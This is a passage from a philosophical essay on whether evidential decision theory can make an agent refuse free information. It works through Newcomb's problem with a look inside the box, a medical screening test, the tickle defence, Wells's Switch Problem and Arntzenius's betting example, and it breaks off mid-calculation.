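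Suppose the prizes are the same as before and the predictor is 99 percent accurate. If the agent looks and sees the million, taking one box gets her 1,000,000 and taking both gets her 1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, taking one box gets her 0 and taking both gets her 1,000. Once she has seen what is in the box, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so she takes both boxes in either case. If she does not look, she takes one box, as in the standard problem.

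She can foresee all this, so for her a decision to look is also evidence that she will take both boxes and that the predictor expected it:

V(look) = V(both boxes) = 11,000

V(do not look) = V(one box) = 990,000

An evidential agent declines to look inside the opaque box, and she would pay up to 979,000 to avoid looking. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a version in which agents must pay a fee to choose without looking. He finds that an evidential agent would pay up to 799,000 if the predictor is 90 percent accurate. She would pay up to 19,000 even if the predictor is only 51 percent accurate.

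A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks inside the opaque box, so she is indifferent to looking and would pay nothing to avoid it.

Skyrms credits the finding that Good's theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory to a 1980 article by Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz on betting and the acquisition of information, and to his own 1982 article on causal decision theory. Wells lists Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper as the earliest of several works that discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with a look inside the box.

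In a similar problem, Transparent Newcomb, the agent cannot decline to look. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines it with two transparent boxes, the second of which contains the million only if the predictor expected the agent to take one box on seeing the million. Even if an evidential agent could close her eyes before choosing, this would not help her, because she would take both boxes if she saw the million, and the predictor has probably foreseen that. Taking one box with her eyes closed is no evidence that she would have done so with them open. In Skyrms's version, the prediction is about what she actually does, so not looking affects her evidence.

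### A blurred look

In a constructed extension of the example, the agent can only glimpse the inside of the box in poor light. The glimpse gives her a signal, "full" or "empty", which is wrong with probability x, below one half, whatever the box contains. Assume that the error is independent of her choice and that the predictor is still 99 percent accurate whichever choice she makes.

Suppose the signal is "empty". Before the signal, the odds that the million is there were 99 to 1 given that she takes one box, and 1 to 99 given that she takes both. Bayes's rule then gives:

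c(million given one box & "empty") = 99x / (1 + 98x)

c(million given both boxes & "empty") = x / (99 − 98x)

Taking both boxes adds a guaranteed $1,000, so she prefers one box only if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. When x is very small, the first probability is about 99x and the second about x/99, a difference of about 98.99x. This exceeds 0.001 when x is above about 0.0000101, or roughly 1 in 99,000. The difference is the same after a "full" signal, so the threshold is too.

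The table gives the evidential values on either side of the threshold, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Error rate | Signal | One box | Both boxes | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | "Full" | 999,990 | 910,836 | One box |
| 1 in 1,000 | "Empty" | 90,164 | 1,010 | One box |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | "Full" | 1,000,000 | 1,000,901 | Both boxes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | "Empty" | 99 | 1,000 | Both boxes |

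Above the threshold, she takes one box after either signal, so looking is worth 990,000, the same as not looking. Below it, she takes both boxes after either signal, and the value of looking falls to 11,000. A tiny improvement in the light can therefore reduce that value by 979,000. Good's landowner would never prefer a less accurate test, because she could always make an accurate test less informative herself, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether to ignore the result.

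### Where the proof breaks down

Good's formula for the value of looking weights each possible finding by the agent's current credence in it. Suppose an evidential agent is sure that she will decline to look and will take one box. Her credence that the million is there is then 0.99, so the formula gives looking a value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than not looking. Schwarz uses the same kind of calculation to show that the formula is wrong for evidential decision theory. The agent's credence of 0.99 depends on her expecting to take one box. If she looks, she will take both boxes, and she will probably find the opaque one empty.

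The table shows how likely each lesson is, given what she does.

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She looks | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| She does not look and takes one box | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| She does not look and takes both boxes | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Whether the opaque box is full or empty, looking and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box without looking. But Good's proof requires each possibility to have the same probability whether or not the agent looks, and here the probabilities are reversed.

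In symbols, Schwarz's two sufficient conditions for the theorem under evidential decision theory are as follows, for every act A, lesson E and outcome O:

(1) c(E given that she does not look & A) = c(E given that she looks)

(2) c(O given that she does not look & A & E) = c(O given that she looks & A & E)

Looking in the box meets the second condition because it doesn't change the payoffs. For example, if the opaque box is empty and she takes both boxes, she gets $1,000 whether or not she looked. Looking fails the first condition because the probability that the box is empty is 0.99 given that she looks, but 0.01 given that she takes one box without looking.

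The first condition is stronger than the proof requires. The proof compares looking with B, the best act without looking, so each lesson only has to have the same probability given that she looks as given that she does B without looking. In the blurred look with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, she takes one box after either signal, so each signal has the same probability given that she looks as given that she takes one box without looking. The signals have different probabilities given that she takes both boxes, which violates Schwarz's condition, but looking still doesn't lower her expected utility.

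The theorem fails for an evidential agent even if the contents of the box are replaced with more suitable states. Schwarz points out that evidential decision theory can also use Savage's framework if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, the states could be "the prediction is accurate" and "the prediction is inaccurate", with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 whichever act she chooses. But these states are no longer independent of her act once she has seen an empty box, because the prediction was then accurate if she takes both boxes and inaccurate if she takes one.

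### Is it irrational to pay for ignorance?

The case may look like an objection to evidential decision theory itself. Whether the opaque box contains the million is settled before the agent receives the offer. Suppose she pays $500,000 to avoid looking and then takes only that box. Whatever the box contains, she ends up $501,000 poorer than if she had looked and taken both.

She also lacks the usual excuses for avoiding information. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to mislead him, and the compulsive loser expected to choose badly, but this agent expects to see accurately and to choose correctly by her own theory. Yet Wells notes that if she could commit to looking and then taking one box whatever she saw, evidential decision theory would recommend it, so the theory would recommend that she arrange not to follow it later. Wells accepts that this can be sensible for someone who expects to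 become irrational, lose information or change her values, but the agent expects none of these.

It would be a mistake to object that evidential agents avoid bad news for its own sake. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay defending evidential reasoning, considers a patient who gives a false address so that the result of a lung biopsy cannot reach her. Giving a false address does not make it any more likely that she is healthy, since people with good and bad results are equally likely to do it. An evidential agent therefore has no reason to do this, and she has a good reason not to if the result would help her choose a treatment. In Newcomb's problem, the agent only wants to avoid learning what is in the box before she chooses, and she will learn it as soon as she opens the box.

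### The reply that refusers end up richer

A defender of evidential decision theory can point out that people who decline the look and take one box average $990,000, while people who look and take both average $11,000. Wells rejects evidential decision theory, but he agrees that its followers end up richer in this case, even after paying his fee.

However, someone who looks and then takes only the opaque box, whatever she sees, does better still, averaging $990,000 without paying a fee. About one time in a hundred, she sees that the opaque box is empty, takes it anyway and leaves the visible $1,000 behind. Evidential and causal decision theory agree that this is irrational. So if average wealth decided what was rational, it would count against the evidential agent who pays the fee as well as the causal agent.

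Causal theorists say that the difference in wealth reflects a difference in opportunity. Lewis (1981) replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that people who take both boxes never had a choice about whether to have a million. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will pay. Ahmed (2019) argues in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* that philosophers who accept the usual claim about Frankfurt cases cannot consistently use this defence. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to make an agent choose a certain way but never has to step in, because the agent chooses that way herself. The usual claim is that she lacks the opportunity to do otherwise. Causal theorists who reject that claim can still use the defence against Ahmed's argument.

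Wells also describes a problem in which an evidential agent refuses information and ends up poorer, although everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can choose to take it free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has already forecast her choice and sets a light according to this table.

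| | Predicted to take it free | Predicted to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | A coin toss decides |
| Invoice in the box | A coin toss decides | Light off |

She can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. Before she sees the light, both theories agree that paying for the box is wasteful. At that point, her choice is no evidence about the contents, so taking the box free is worth 1,000 and paying for it is worth −2,000.

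Seeing the light changes this for an evidential agent. If it is on, paying for the box is strong evidence that the predictor expected her to pay, and in that case the light means that the cheque is there. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, paying is then worth about $2,900 and taking the box free about $2,700. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,700 and taking the box free about −$3,900. She would therefore pay for the box whatever she saw, so looking at the light is worth −$2,000 to her beforehand. She instead pays $2,000 to avoid the light and then takes the box free, which is worth −$1,000. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. The evidential agent would also average $1,000 if avoiding the light cost nothing, so she ends up poorer because of the $2,000 she pays to avoid it.

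Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. He argues that the example could stand for any of four problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. He also offers a case in which causal agents do worse than evidential agents with the same opportunities. According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Ahmed objects that the two agents Wells compares are not in comparable situations, because at the first stage they have different evidence about what they will do at the second.

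Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's original problem, where people who will take one box think the opaque box is full and people who will take both think it is empty. If this difference makes the comparison of wealth unfair in Wells's case, it also makes the comparison unfair in Newcomb's problem, which evidential theorists rely on.

Weatherson adds a case in which the difference in wealth doesn't depend on what the agents expect to do later. An agent sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then tries to guess how the coin landed. Under evidential decision theory, she says "up" after heads and "down" after tails, which reveals the result to the demon, and she averages 42 units. Under a causal theory that Gallow defends, she says "up" however the coin lands, so the demon learns nothing from her announcement, and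 she averages 127 units.

Most of that advantage comes from a prize of 400 when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong. If this prize were below 60, the evidential agent would do better on average, although the advice of both theories would stay the same. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot consistently appeal to average wealth, though he does not think his case refutes their theory. His example is a strong reason not to defend ignorance on the basis of money alone.

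### The reply that there is no new fault

Another reply is that declining to look follows from taking one box in the original problem. An evidential agent assigns 11,000 to looking and 990,000 to not looking, the same values she assigns to taking both boxes and taking one. She is right to decline if it is reasonable to weigh acts by the evidence they provide, and if it isn't, she already makes that mistake in the original problem.

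This reply succeeds against a critic who accepts her reasons for taking one box but not her reasons for declining to look. But the offer creates a conflict that the original problem lacks. Instead of making one choice and being content with it, she foresees a later choice of her own that she would pay to prevent. Whether this is a further fault depends on whether a rational agent's plans must agree across time. If they must, causal decision theory has a similar problem, since the anxious patient also foresaw a later choice that she wanted to avoid.

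Ahmed makes a related point in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. A critic might object that the agent who pays to avoid looking violates the principle that nobody should make a sequence of choices that she knows in advance will leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, by Schwarz, reports that Ahmed has an example in which causal decision theory violates this principle too. The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem and then has to bet on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. Causal theorists therefore cannot use the principle against evidential decision theory without also condemning their own theory, but this does not show that paying to avoid looking is rational.

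### The reply that she could bind herself

An agent who could bind herself to take one box would lose nothing by looking. Wells imagines such an agent writing down her decisions for every stage and giving them to a proxy, who carries them out while she watches from a soundproof cell. If the predictor is just as accurate about people who do this, "look, then take one box" is worth 990,000. Looking can no longer affect what she does, so it neither helps nor harms her. Even if she sees that the opaque box is empty, the proxy will leave the $1,000 behind.

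An evidential agent can still decline to look in the box even if she evaluates whole plans. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) distinguishes evidential agents that treat only their next action as evidence from those that treat their whole future policy as evidence. The second kind would value "look, then take one box" at 990,000. But in the paper's framework, a policy must also remain optimal at every later stage, and once the agent has seen inside the box, taking only one is not optimal. The only policy that includes looking and meets this requirement is to look and then take both boxes. That policy is worth 11,000, so the agent declines to look.

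The first kind of agent relies on its existing beliefs about what it will do later. If it were wrongly certain that it would take one box after looking, it would assign probability 0.99 to seeing the million. It would also know that taking both boxes is better once the contents are visible, so it would assign looking a value of 991,000, the same mistaken value that Good's formula gave, and accept the offer.

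Wells attributes to Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne the view that a theory is not at fault if its strange consequences arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He objects that an agent who can bind herself has different options and so faces a different decision problem, and that giving good advice there does not make up for a theory's bad advice in the original problem. He adds that an inability to bind oneself cannot explain why evidential agents do worse than causal agents in the problem with the light, because the causal agents cannot bind themselves either.

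Wells finds a weaker principle more plausible, on which a strange consequence of a theory is excusable if no theory can avoid it unless agents can bind themselves. This principle does not excuse an evidential agent's paying to avoid a look into Newcomb's box, because a causal agent who cannot bind herself would never pay to avoid the look.

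## A screening test taken mostly by people who are ill

An evidential agent can also decline free information when there is no predictor and no later choice that she wants to prevent. Suppose a clinic offers a free and perfectly accurate test for an illness. Twenty percent of the people who take the test are ill, compared with 5 percent of those who do not, but taking the test does not make anyone ill. The agent knows these rates and nothing that sets her apart from other people, so her credence that she is ill is 0.2 given that she takes the test and 0.05 given that she does not. The table shows what each outcome is worth to her.

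| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | −40 | −10 |
| No treatment | −100 | 0 |

If she takes the test, she will have the treatment only after a positive result. If she does not take the test, she will go without treatment, because that is worth −5 and having the treatment is worth −11.5.

V(test) = 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 0 = −8

V(no test) = 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 0 = −5

An evidential agent therefore declines the test, and she would give up as much as 3 to avoid it. If her credence in illness were 0.05 whether or not she took the test, taking it would improve her prospects from −5 to −2. But deciding to take it raises that credence to 0.2, which lowers the value of testing from −2 to −8. If 5 percent of people who do not take the test are ill, she declines when more than 12.5 percent of those who take it are ill.

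A causal agent weights the states by her present credence that she is ill, which depends on how likely she thinks she is to take the test. If her credence that she will take it is 0.5, her credence that she is ill is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

U(test) = 0.125 × (−40) = −5

U(no test) = 0.125 × (−100) = −12.5

She takes the test whatever her credence that she will take it. If she is ill, the test leads to treatment and saves her 60, and if she is healthy, she loses nothing by taking it. The anxious patient's reason for declining does not apply, because this test is perfect.

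As in Newcomb's problem, the people who decline do better on average, at −5 compared with −8 for those who take the test. The causal theorist will answer that the people who took the test were more often ill to begin with. Without the test, they would have averaged −20 if none of them had the treatment and −16 if all of them did.

### Why a promise would not help

In Newcomb's problem, a binding promise to take one box would make it harmless to look inside the opaque box, but no such promise helps in the screening case. Given that she takes the test, having the treatment only after a positive result is worth −8, always having it is worth −16, and never having it is worth −20. She already expects to follow the best of these plans, and it is still worse than −5. Her decision to take the test is evidence that she is ill, and no promise about treatment can change that. She would not object if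 the clinic tested everyone's blood without asking, because being tested would then not be evidence of illness.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, draw a related distinction. An agent who pays not to learn what is in Newcomb's box is protecting a later choice. Isaacs and Levinstein think this may be a problem for evidential decision theory but does not show that the theory mismanages the news, so they offer a different case to show that.

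John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds, and a light flashes once in each. Each flash is green with probability 0.9 after heads and red with probability 0.9 after tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it will flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he will make the same decision every time he sees red, and he has just seen red.

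If John does not pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he pays, he may already be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged himself, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. His exact credence if he pays depends on disputed questions about how to reason without knowing what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid these questions by making one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, in a random order. In that version, his credence in torture is about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he does not.

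An evidential agent who cares far more about torture than about a dollar will pay, although paying cannot affect the coin and no later choice of any importance depends on it. People who pay are tortured as often as people who don't, so John, unlike the patient who declines the test, cannot defend his choice by pointing to better results. Isaacs and Levinstein add that John should not pay under functional decision theory either. An agent following that theory considers what would follow from each possible output of her decision procedure, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. They conclude that taking one box need not come from managing the news, whereas John's payment does.

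### The tickle defence

Defenders of evidential decision theory can reply that a real patient knows things about herself that the clinic's statistics leave out. Ellery Eells developed this reply in the early 1980s, and Richard Jeffrey explored a similar one. Eells's reply is called the tickle defence because it assumes that whatever inclines an agent to act produces something she can notice beforehand, like a tickle.

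Suppose the illness causes tiredness and only tired people take the test. The table gives another constructed example, dividing 200 people in a way that fits the clinic's rates.

| | Took the test | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Tired and ill | 20 | 5 |
| Tired but healthy | 80 | 20 |
| Not tired | 0 | 75 |

In both columns, 20 percent of tired people are ill, and nobody who isn't tired is ill. Once the agent knows whether she is tired, her decision to take the test gives her no further evidence about the illness. In the usual terminology, tiredness screens off the decision from the illness.

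Suppose she is tired. Her credence in illness is now 0.2 whether or not she takes the test. Without the test, her best choice is to have the treatment straight away:

V(test) = 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 0 = −8

V(no test) = 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × (−10) = −16

She takes the test, as a causal agent would. Her prospects are worse than the −5 she assigned to declining when she ignored her tiredness, but declining now would not make her less likely to be ill. If she isn't tired, she knows that she is healthy, so the test neither helps nor harms her. The test looks like a bad choice when tired and non-tired people are combined, but it isn't one for either group. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

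Isaacs and Levinstein describe Eells as arguing that, in Newcomb's problem, both the prediction and the act depend on the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she can feel which way these incline her before she acts. Similarly, a patient would not need a physical symptom. If the illness made people want the test for no reason they could name, she could still notice that she wanted it.

In a 1982 book, Eells assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent of one another once the cause is given. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend evidential decision theory without this assumption. They argue that their defence relies on assumptions about rational deliberation rather than causation, and that these assumptions are weak enough to make it a strong justification of the theory.

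### When the defence fails

The defence fails if the illness also influences the decision in a way the patient cannot detect. Taking the test would then be bad news even after she allowed for her tiredness. But a small remaining correlation would not change her decision. If 20 percent of tired people who take the test are ill, a tired evidential agent declines it only if fewer than 8 percent of tired people who decline it are ill.

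Evidence can also arise between deciding and acting. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, observes that if an agent is not certain to do what she has decided, a correlation between her act and the state can survive her deliberation. He mentions Bas van Fraassen's example, reported by Jeffrey, of a prisoner's dilemma played against a clone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player may know what he has decided and still learn something about his clone from whether he goes through with it. The same could happen at the clinic if, among tired people who book the test, those who are ill are more likely to keep the appointment.

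Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the defence cannot help John. Actually paying to rig the device is what makes the red light weaker evidence, so noticing an inclination to pay would not remove the connection.

Skyrms also proves that self-knowledge cannot make evidential and causal decision theory agree in every case. In his example, a "nice demon" has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged for her to get a reward if the prediction is right. The reward is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She is certain that the demon is right, and her initial credence that it predicted the first act is 0.9.

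The first act has an evidential value of 1 and the second a value of 2. These values stay the same however long she deliberates, provided that her changes of credence never expose her to a set of bets on which she is sure to lose. As she comes close to choosing the first act, its causal value approaches 1 and that of the second approaches 0. She can therefore settle on the first act by causal reasoning while evidential reasoning still favours the second. Skyrms allows that a defender might deny that a rational agent could start with such credences. His proof also doesn't affect the tired patient's case, where her knowledge that she is tired is enough to make the two theories agree.

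### Would she want to know her own symptoms?

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms raises a different objection to this line of defence. Even if knowing enough about herself would make an agent's act independent of the state, she still has to decide whether to acquire that knowledge, and an evidential agent may prefer not to. In Newcomb's problem, she would not want self-knowledge that led her to take both boxes, just as she would not want to look inside the opaque box.

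The objection also applies to the clinic. Suppose the agent has not noticed whether she is tired but could find out by keeping a sleep diary for a week. Suppose too that 80 percent of people who keep a diary find that they are tired, that 20 percent of those are ill, and that only 5 percent of people who keep no diary and take no test are ill. If she keeps the diary, she will take the test if she turns out to be tired:

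V(diary) = 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 0 = −6.4

Declining both the diary and the test is worth −5, so she declines both. She avoids the knowledge that would have made the test acceptable to her, because looking for it is a symptom of the illness.

A defender can reply that people often learn about their symptoms and motives without deciding to. Someone who can hardly get out of bed knows that she is tired without keeping a diary, and she cannot decline information she already has. This seems right, but the defence then explains only why an evidential agent takes the test when she already knows what inclines her towards it. It does not show that she should find out if she doesn't know.

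Too much self-knowledge creates another difficulty. Skyrms (1990) points out that an agent who is certain from the start that she will maximize causal value in Newcomb's problem must already be certain that she will take both boxes. Her credence that she will take one box is then 0, so her credences conditional on taking one box are undefined, and so is the evidential value of that act. The two theories no longer give conflicting advice, but only because evidential decision theory can no longer compare the two acts.

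### Choosing which act will be required

An evidential agent can also use free information to control what her theory will require of her. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells (2020) introduces the idea with a student who has a test tomorrow. The student ought to study, because she cares about passing and expects to pass only if she studies. Wells asks whether the student can rationally do something she knows will make it rational not to study.

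If the student drank a bottle of mouthwash, she ought to go to hospital instead of studying, but drinking it would be irrational. Taking a pill that made her forget the test would also be irrational. She could consult a record of how past students did, which might show that studying makes no difference. But she cannot be confident that it will, because then she would already have no good reason to study.

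Wells accepts that an inquiry can be very likely to favour a particular act. Suppose one of 100 passengers split evenly between two planes is carrying explosives, and an agent can have one randomly chosen passenger on plane A scanned. She can be 99 percent confident that the scan will find nothing and so give her a slight reason to board plane A. But Wells suspects that no rational inquiry can be certain to favour an act chosen in advance. He calls such an inquiry "rationalization" and argues that evidential decision theory permits it.

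His worked example is the Switch Problem, in which Sue must take one of two opaque boxes, A and B, one of which contains $100. A predictor has forecast her choice and used coin tosses to place the money and set two hidden switches, one red and one green. For each prediction, four arrangements of the money and switches are equally likely.

| Predicted choice | Money in | Red switch | Green switch |
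|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | On | On |
| A | A | Off | On |
| A | B | Off | On |
| A | B | Off | Off |
| B | B | On | On |
| B | B | On | Off |
| B | A | On | Off |
| B | A | Off | Off |

Sue can look at either switch before she chooses, but not both. Wells assumes for simplicity that she believes the predictor is perfectly reliable. If she takes A, the predictor expected that, and the money is in A in two of the four arrangements. Taking A without looking is therefore worth 50, and so is taking B.

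Suppose she looks at the red switch and sees that it is on. If she takes A, only the arrangement in the first row is possible, so she is sure to get the money. If she takes B, the money is in B in two of the three possible arrangements. Evidential decision theory therefore requires her to take A. The next table gives the values for both positions of the switch.

| Red switch | Take A | Take B |
|---|---|---|
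| On | 100 | 66.7 |
| Off | 33.3 | 0 |

If she looks at the red switch, she will take A whatever she sees. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the red switch is on with probability 1/4, and looking at it is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 33.3 = 50. By the same reasoning, looking at the green switch means she will have to take B, and is also worth 50. All four of her options are equally good at the start, so she can choose which box her theory will require her to take by choosing which switch to look at.

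To show how strange this is, Wells gives Sue a duplicate called Lu, who will share the winnings with her. They have no common language. Sue looks at the red switch and Lu at the green one. They then struggle over which box to take, although each knew beforehand which side she would be on. Lewis charged that evidential decision theory manages the news, and Wells adds that it recommends "an irrational policy of managing its own requirements".

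Causal decision theory does not give Sue this control. If she thinks she is equally likely to take either box, each box is still worth 50 after she looks at either switch. If she is certain that she will take A, she should take A when the red switch is on and B when it is off, but she cannot know beforehand whether it will be on.

The Switch Problem does not show that free information can be bad for an evidential agent, since Sue loses nothing by looking. It also does not release anyone from an unwelcome task, because Sue may take either box at first, whereas the student is required to study. Wells suggests adding a one-cent prize for looking at a switch, which would make it impermissible to take a box without looking, but the two boxes would still be equally good. He leaves open whether any case matches the student's exactly.

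Such a case would be hard to find, because a look has the same evidential value as an act if it is certain to lead to that act and is no evidence of anything beyond what the act is evidence of. This is why looking at the red switch is worth 50, and why looking in Newcomb's box is worth the same as taking both boxes. If studying is better than not studying, a look that is sure to lead to not studying is also worse than studying, so evidential decision theory forbids it. To avoid this result, the student would need a reward for looking, or the look would have to be good news in itself.

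Wells answers the objection that his evidential and causal agents face different problems because they expect to choose differently later. He imagines a causal agent who wrongly believes that she will follow evidential decision theory, and says that both boxes remain permissible for her whatever she sees. This is not quite right. If she looks at the green switch, she will be certain that she will take B, and therefore that the predictor expected it. B then has the higher causal value if the switch is on, and A does if it is off. But Wells's conclusion still holds, because she cannot foresee which box causal decision theory will require.

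Ahmed's reply to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* is about the earlier problem with the light, in which the evidential agent ends up poorer. It does not settle whether anything is wrong with Sue's control over her own requirements, which costs her no money.

The Switch Problem has the same structure as the clinic's statistics. Taking A is better than taking B if the red switch is on, and also if it is off, yet it is no better before she looks. Schwarz notes that Ahmed used Simpson's paradox to show that an act can be good news given every answer to a question without being good news before the answer is known. Schwarz thinks defenders of evidential decision theory still need to explain why rational preferences should behave this way.

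They could appeal to the tickle defence. If Sue could detect the inclination the predictor relied on, she would learn nothing more about the prediction from her choice, and the evidential values would match the causal ones. Isaacs and Levinstein think it unclear whether the defence works against a predictor. A defender could also accept that rationalization is sometimes permissible in contrived cases. Wells concedes he has no general proof that it is impossible, and he leaves readers to judge whether permitting it is a fault in the theory.

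## Being told in advance whether a bet will win

Sue lost nothing by looking at a switch, although she knew she would take the same box whatever she saw. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes a bettor who does lose by hearing information that favors the same bet whatever it turns out to be. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and is convinced that the Yankees will win 90 percent of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets, with these payoffs in dollars.

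| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7. Her choice of bet is not evidence about who will win, so she should back the Yankees under both evidential and causal decision theory.

Suppose that before she bets, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose. If he says she will win, the Yankees bet will pay 1 and the Red Sox bet will pay 2. If he says she will lose, the Yankees bet will cost her 2 and the Red Sox bet 1. An evidential agent therefore backs the Red Sox every time. They win one game in ten, so she averages −0.7.

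Arntzenius does not give Mary a way to avoid the announcement. If she had one, she would pay up to 1.4 a game to use it, the difference between 0.7 for betting without the announcement and −0.7 for betting after it.

### A report about a match

If the predictor named the winning team instead, Mary would be glad to listen, because she could back the winner every time and average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, which is 0.4 more than she makes without help. But "you will win" means only that her bet will match the result, and she has not yet chosen her bet. The table shows how likely each announcement is, given what she does.

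| | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| She bets on the Yankees | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| She bets on the Red Sox | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After either announcement, the Red Sox bet pays 1 more than the Yankees bet, but before the announcement the Yankees bet is better because it makes the good announcement much more likely. The clinic's statistics showed the same kind of reversal. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box was evidence about the contents until the agent looked inside, whereas here the bet becomes evidence about the game only after she hears the announcement. Once she knows she will win, backing the Red Sox is conclusive evidence that they will win.

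Arntzenius shows that a bettor can make a similar mistake without a predictor. Suppose Harry divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" and gives each a fixed credence. The Red Sox bet pays 1 more in both, so he backs the Red Sox, just as the student decided not to study because she would either pass or fail. Arntzenius attributes the mistake to the correlation between these possibilities and the choice, since people who back the Yankees win 90 percent of their bets and people who back the Red Sox win 10 percent. Evidential decision theory normally avoids the mistake by weighting each possibility by its probability given the act. After the announcement, one possibility has a probability of 1 whichever bet Mary makes, so the weighting no longer prevents the mistake.

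The predictor's announcements can harm Mary even if he is sometimes wrong. Suppose he is equally likely to be correct whichever team she bets on and whichever team wins (a constructed extension). If he is right more than about 94.6 percent of the time, she backs the Red Sox after either announcement. If he is less accurate, she backs the Yankees after either announcement, and hearing him does her no harm. A small improvement in his accuracy that crosses this threshold can therefore leave her much worse off, as with the blurred look into Newcomb's box.

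### Agreeing with one's later preferences

According to Arntzenius, anyone who can see in advance that she will regret a decision is not being fully rational. He makes this precise in a principle he calls Desire Reflection. Weak Desire Reflection requires present values to agree with expected future values when the changes come from learning, and Desire Reflection extends this requirement to other changes. The principle allows tastes to change. Someone may know that she will soon prefer oranges to bananas, but she should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for it.

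Before the announcement, Mary values the Yankees bet 1.4 more than the Red Sox bet. She knows that afterwards she will value it 1 less than the Red Sox bet, whatever she hears. This violates even the weak form of the principle, because the change comes from learning.

The cause is the conditional credence that evidential decision theory uses. Mary's credence that the Yankees will win, given that she backs them, is now 0.9. It will be 1 if she hears that she will win her bet and 0 if she hears that she will lose. She expects to back the Red Sox, so her credence that she will hear the good announcement is 0.1, and the expected value of her later conditional credence is also 0.1. Her unconditional credence in a Yankees win will be 0 after the good announcement and 1 after the bad one, so its expected value is 0.9, the same as now.

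A dealer could try to exploit the change. If Mary held a Red Sox ticket, she would pay up to 1.4 to exchange it for a Yankees ticket before the announcement, and up to 1 to exchange it back afterwards. Arntzenius discusses a similar scheme with coffee and orange juice. He grants that someone who foresees the second exchange can refuse the first, but he still finds such a foreseeable switch "deeply worrying".

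An evidential theorist could reply that the principle is least secure in cases like this. Arntzenius supported it with the example of advice from a better-informed friend. Suppose such a friend has heard the announcements and advises Mary by evidential reasoning. He will always recommend the Red Sox, and she will lose money by following his advice. Either the friend is reasoning badly, or better-informed advice is not always worth following when the information depends on what the listener does. The case alone does not settle which. Arntzenius argues that causal decision theory satisfies the principle whenever the act and the causal state together determine the outcome, as the bet and the winning team do here. He requires the information to be about the world before the act only when the act and the causal state leave the outcome to chance.

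### What a causal agent does

According to Arntzenius, a causal agent backs the Yankees after either announcement, because his credence that they will win is still 0.9. In a footnote, he assumes that the agent has no credences about which bet he will make. Without this assumption, the agent could combine his credences about his bet with the announcement to learn about the game.

Let r be a causal agent's credence, after the announcement, that she will back the Yankees. If she has heard that she will win, her credence that the Yankees will win must also be r:

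U(Yankees) = r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−2) = 3r − 2

U(Red Sox) = r × (−1) + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 − 3r

The Yankees bet is better if r is above 2/3, and the Red Sox bet is better if it is below. Whichever bet she is confident she will make is the one she should make, so both choices are stable.

If she has heard that she will lose, her credence that the Yankees will win is 1 − r:

U(Yankees) = (1 − r) × 1 + r × (−2) = 1 − 3r

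U(Red Sox) = (1 − r) × (−1) + r × 2 = 3r − 1

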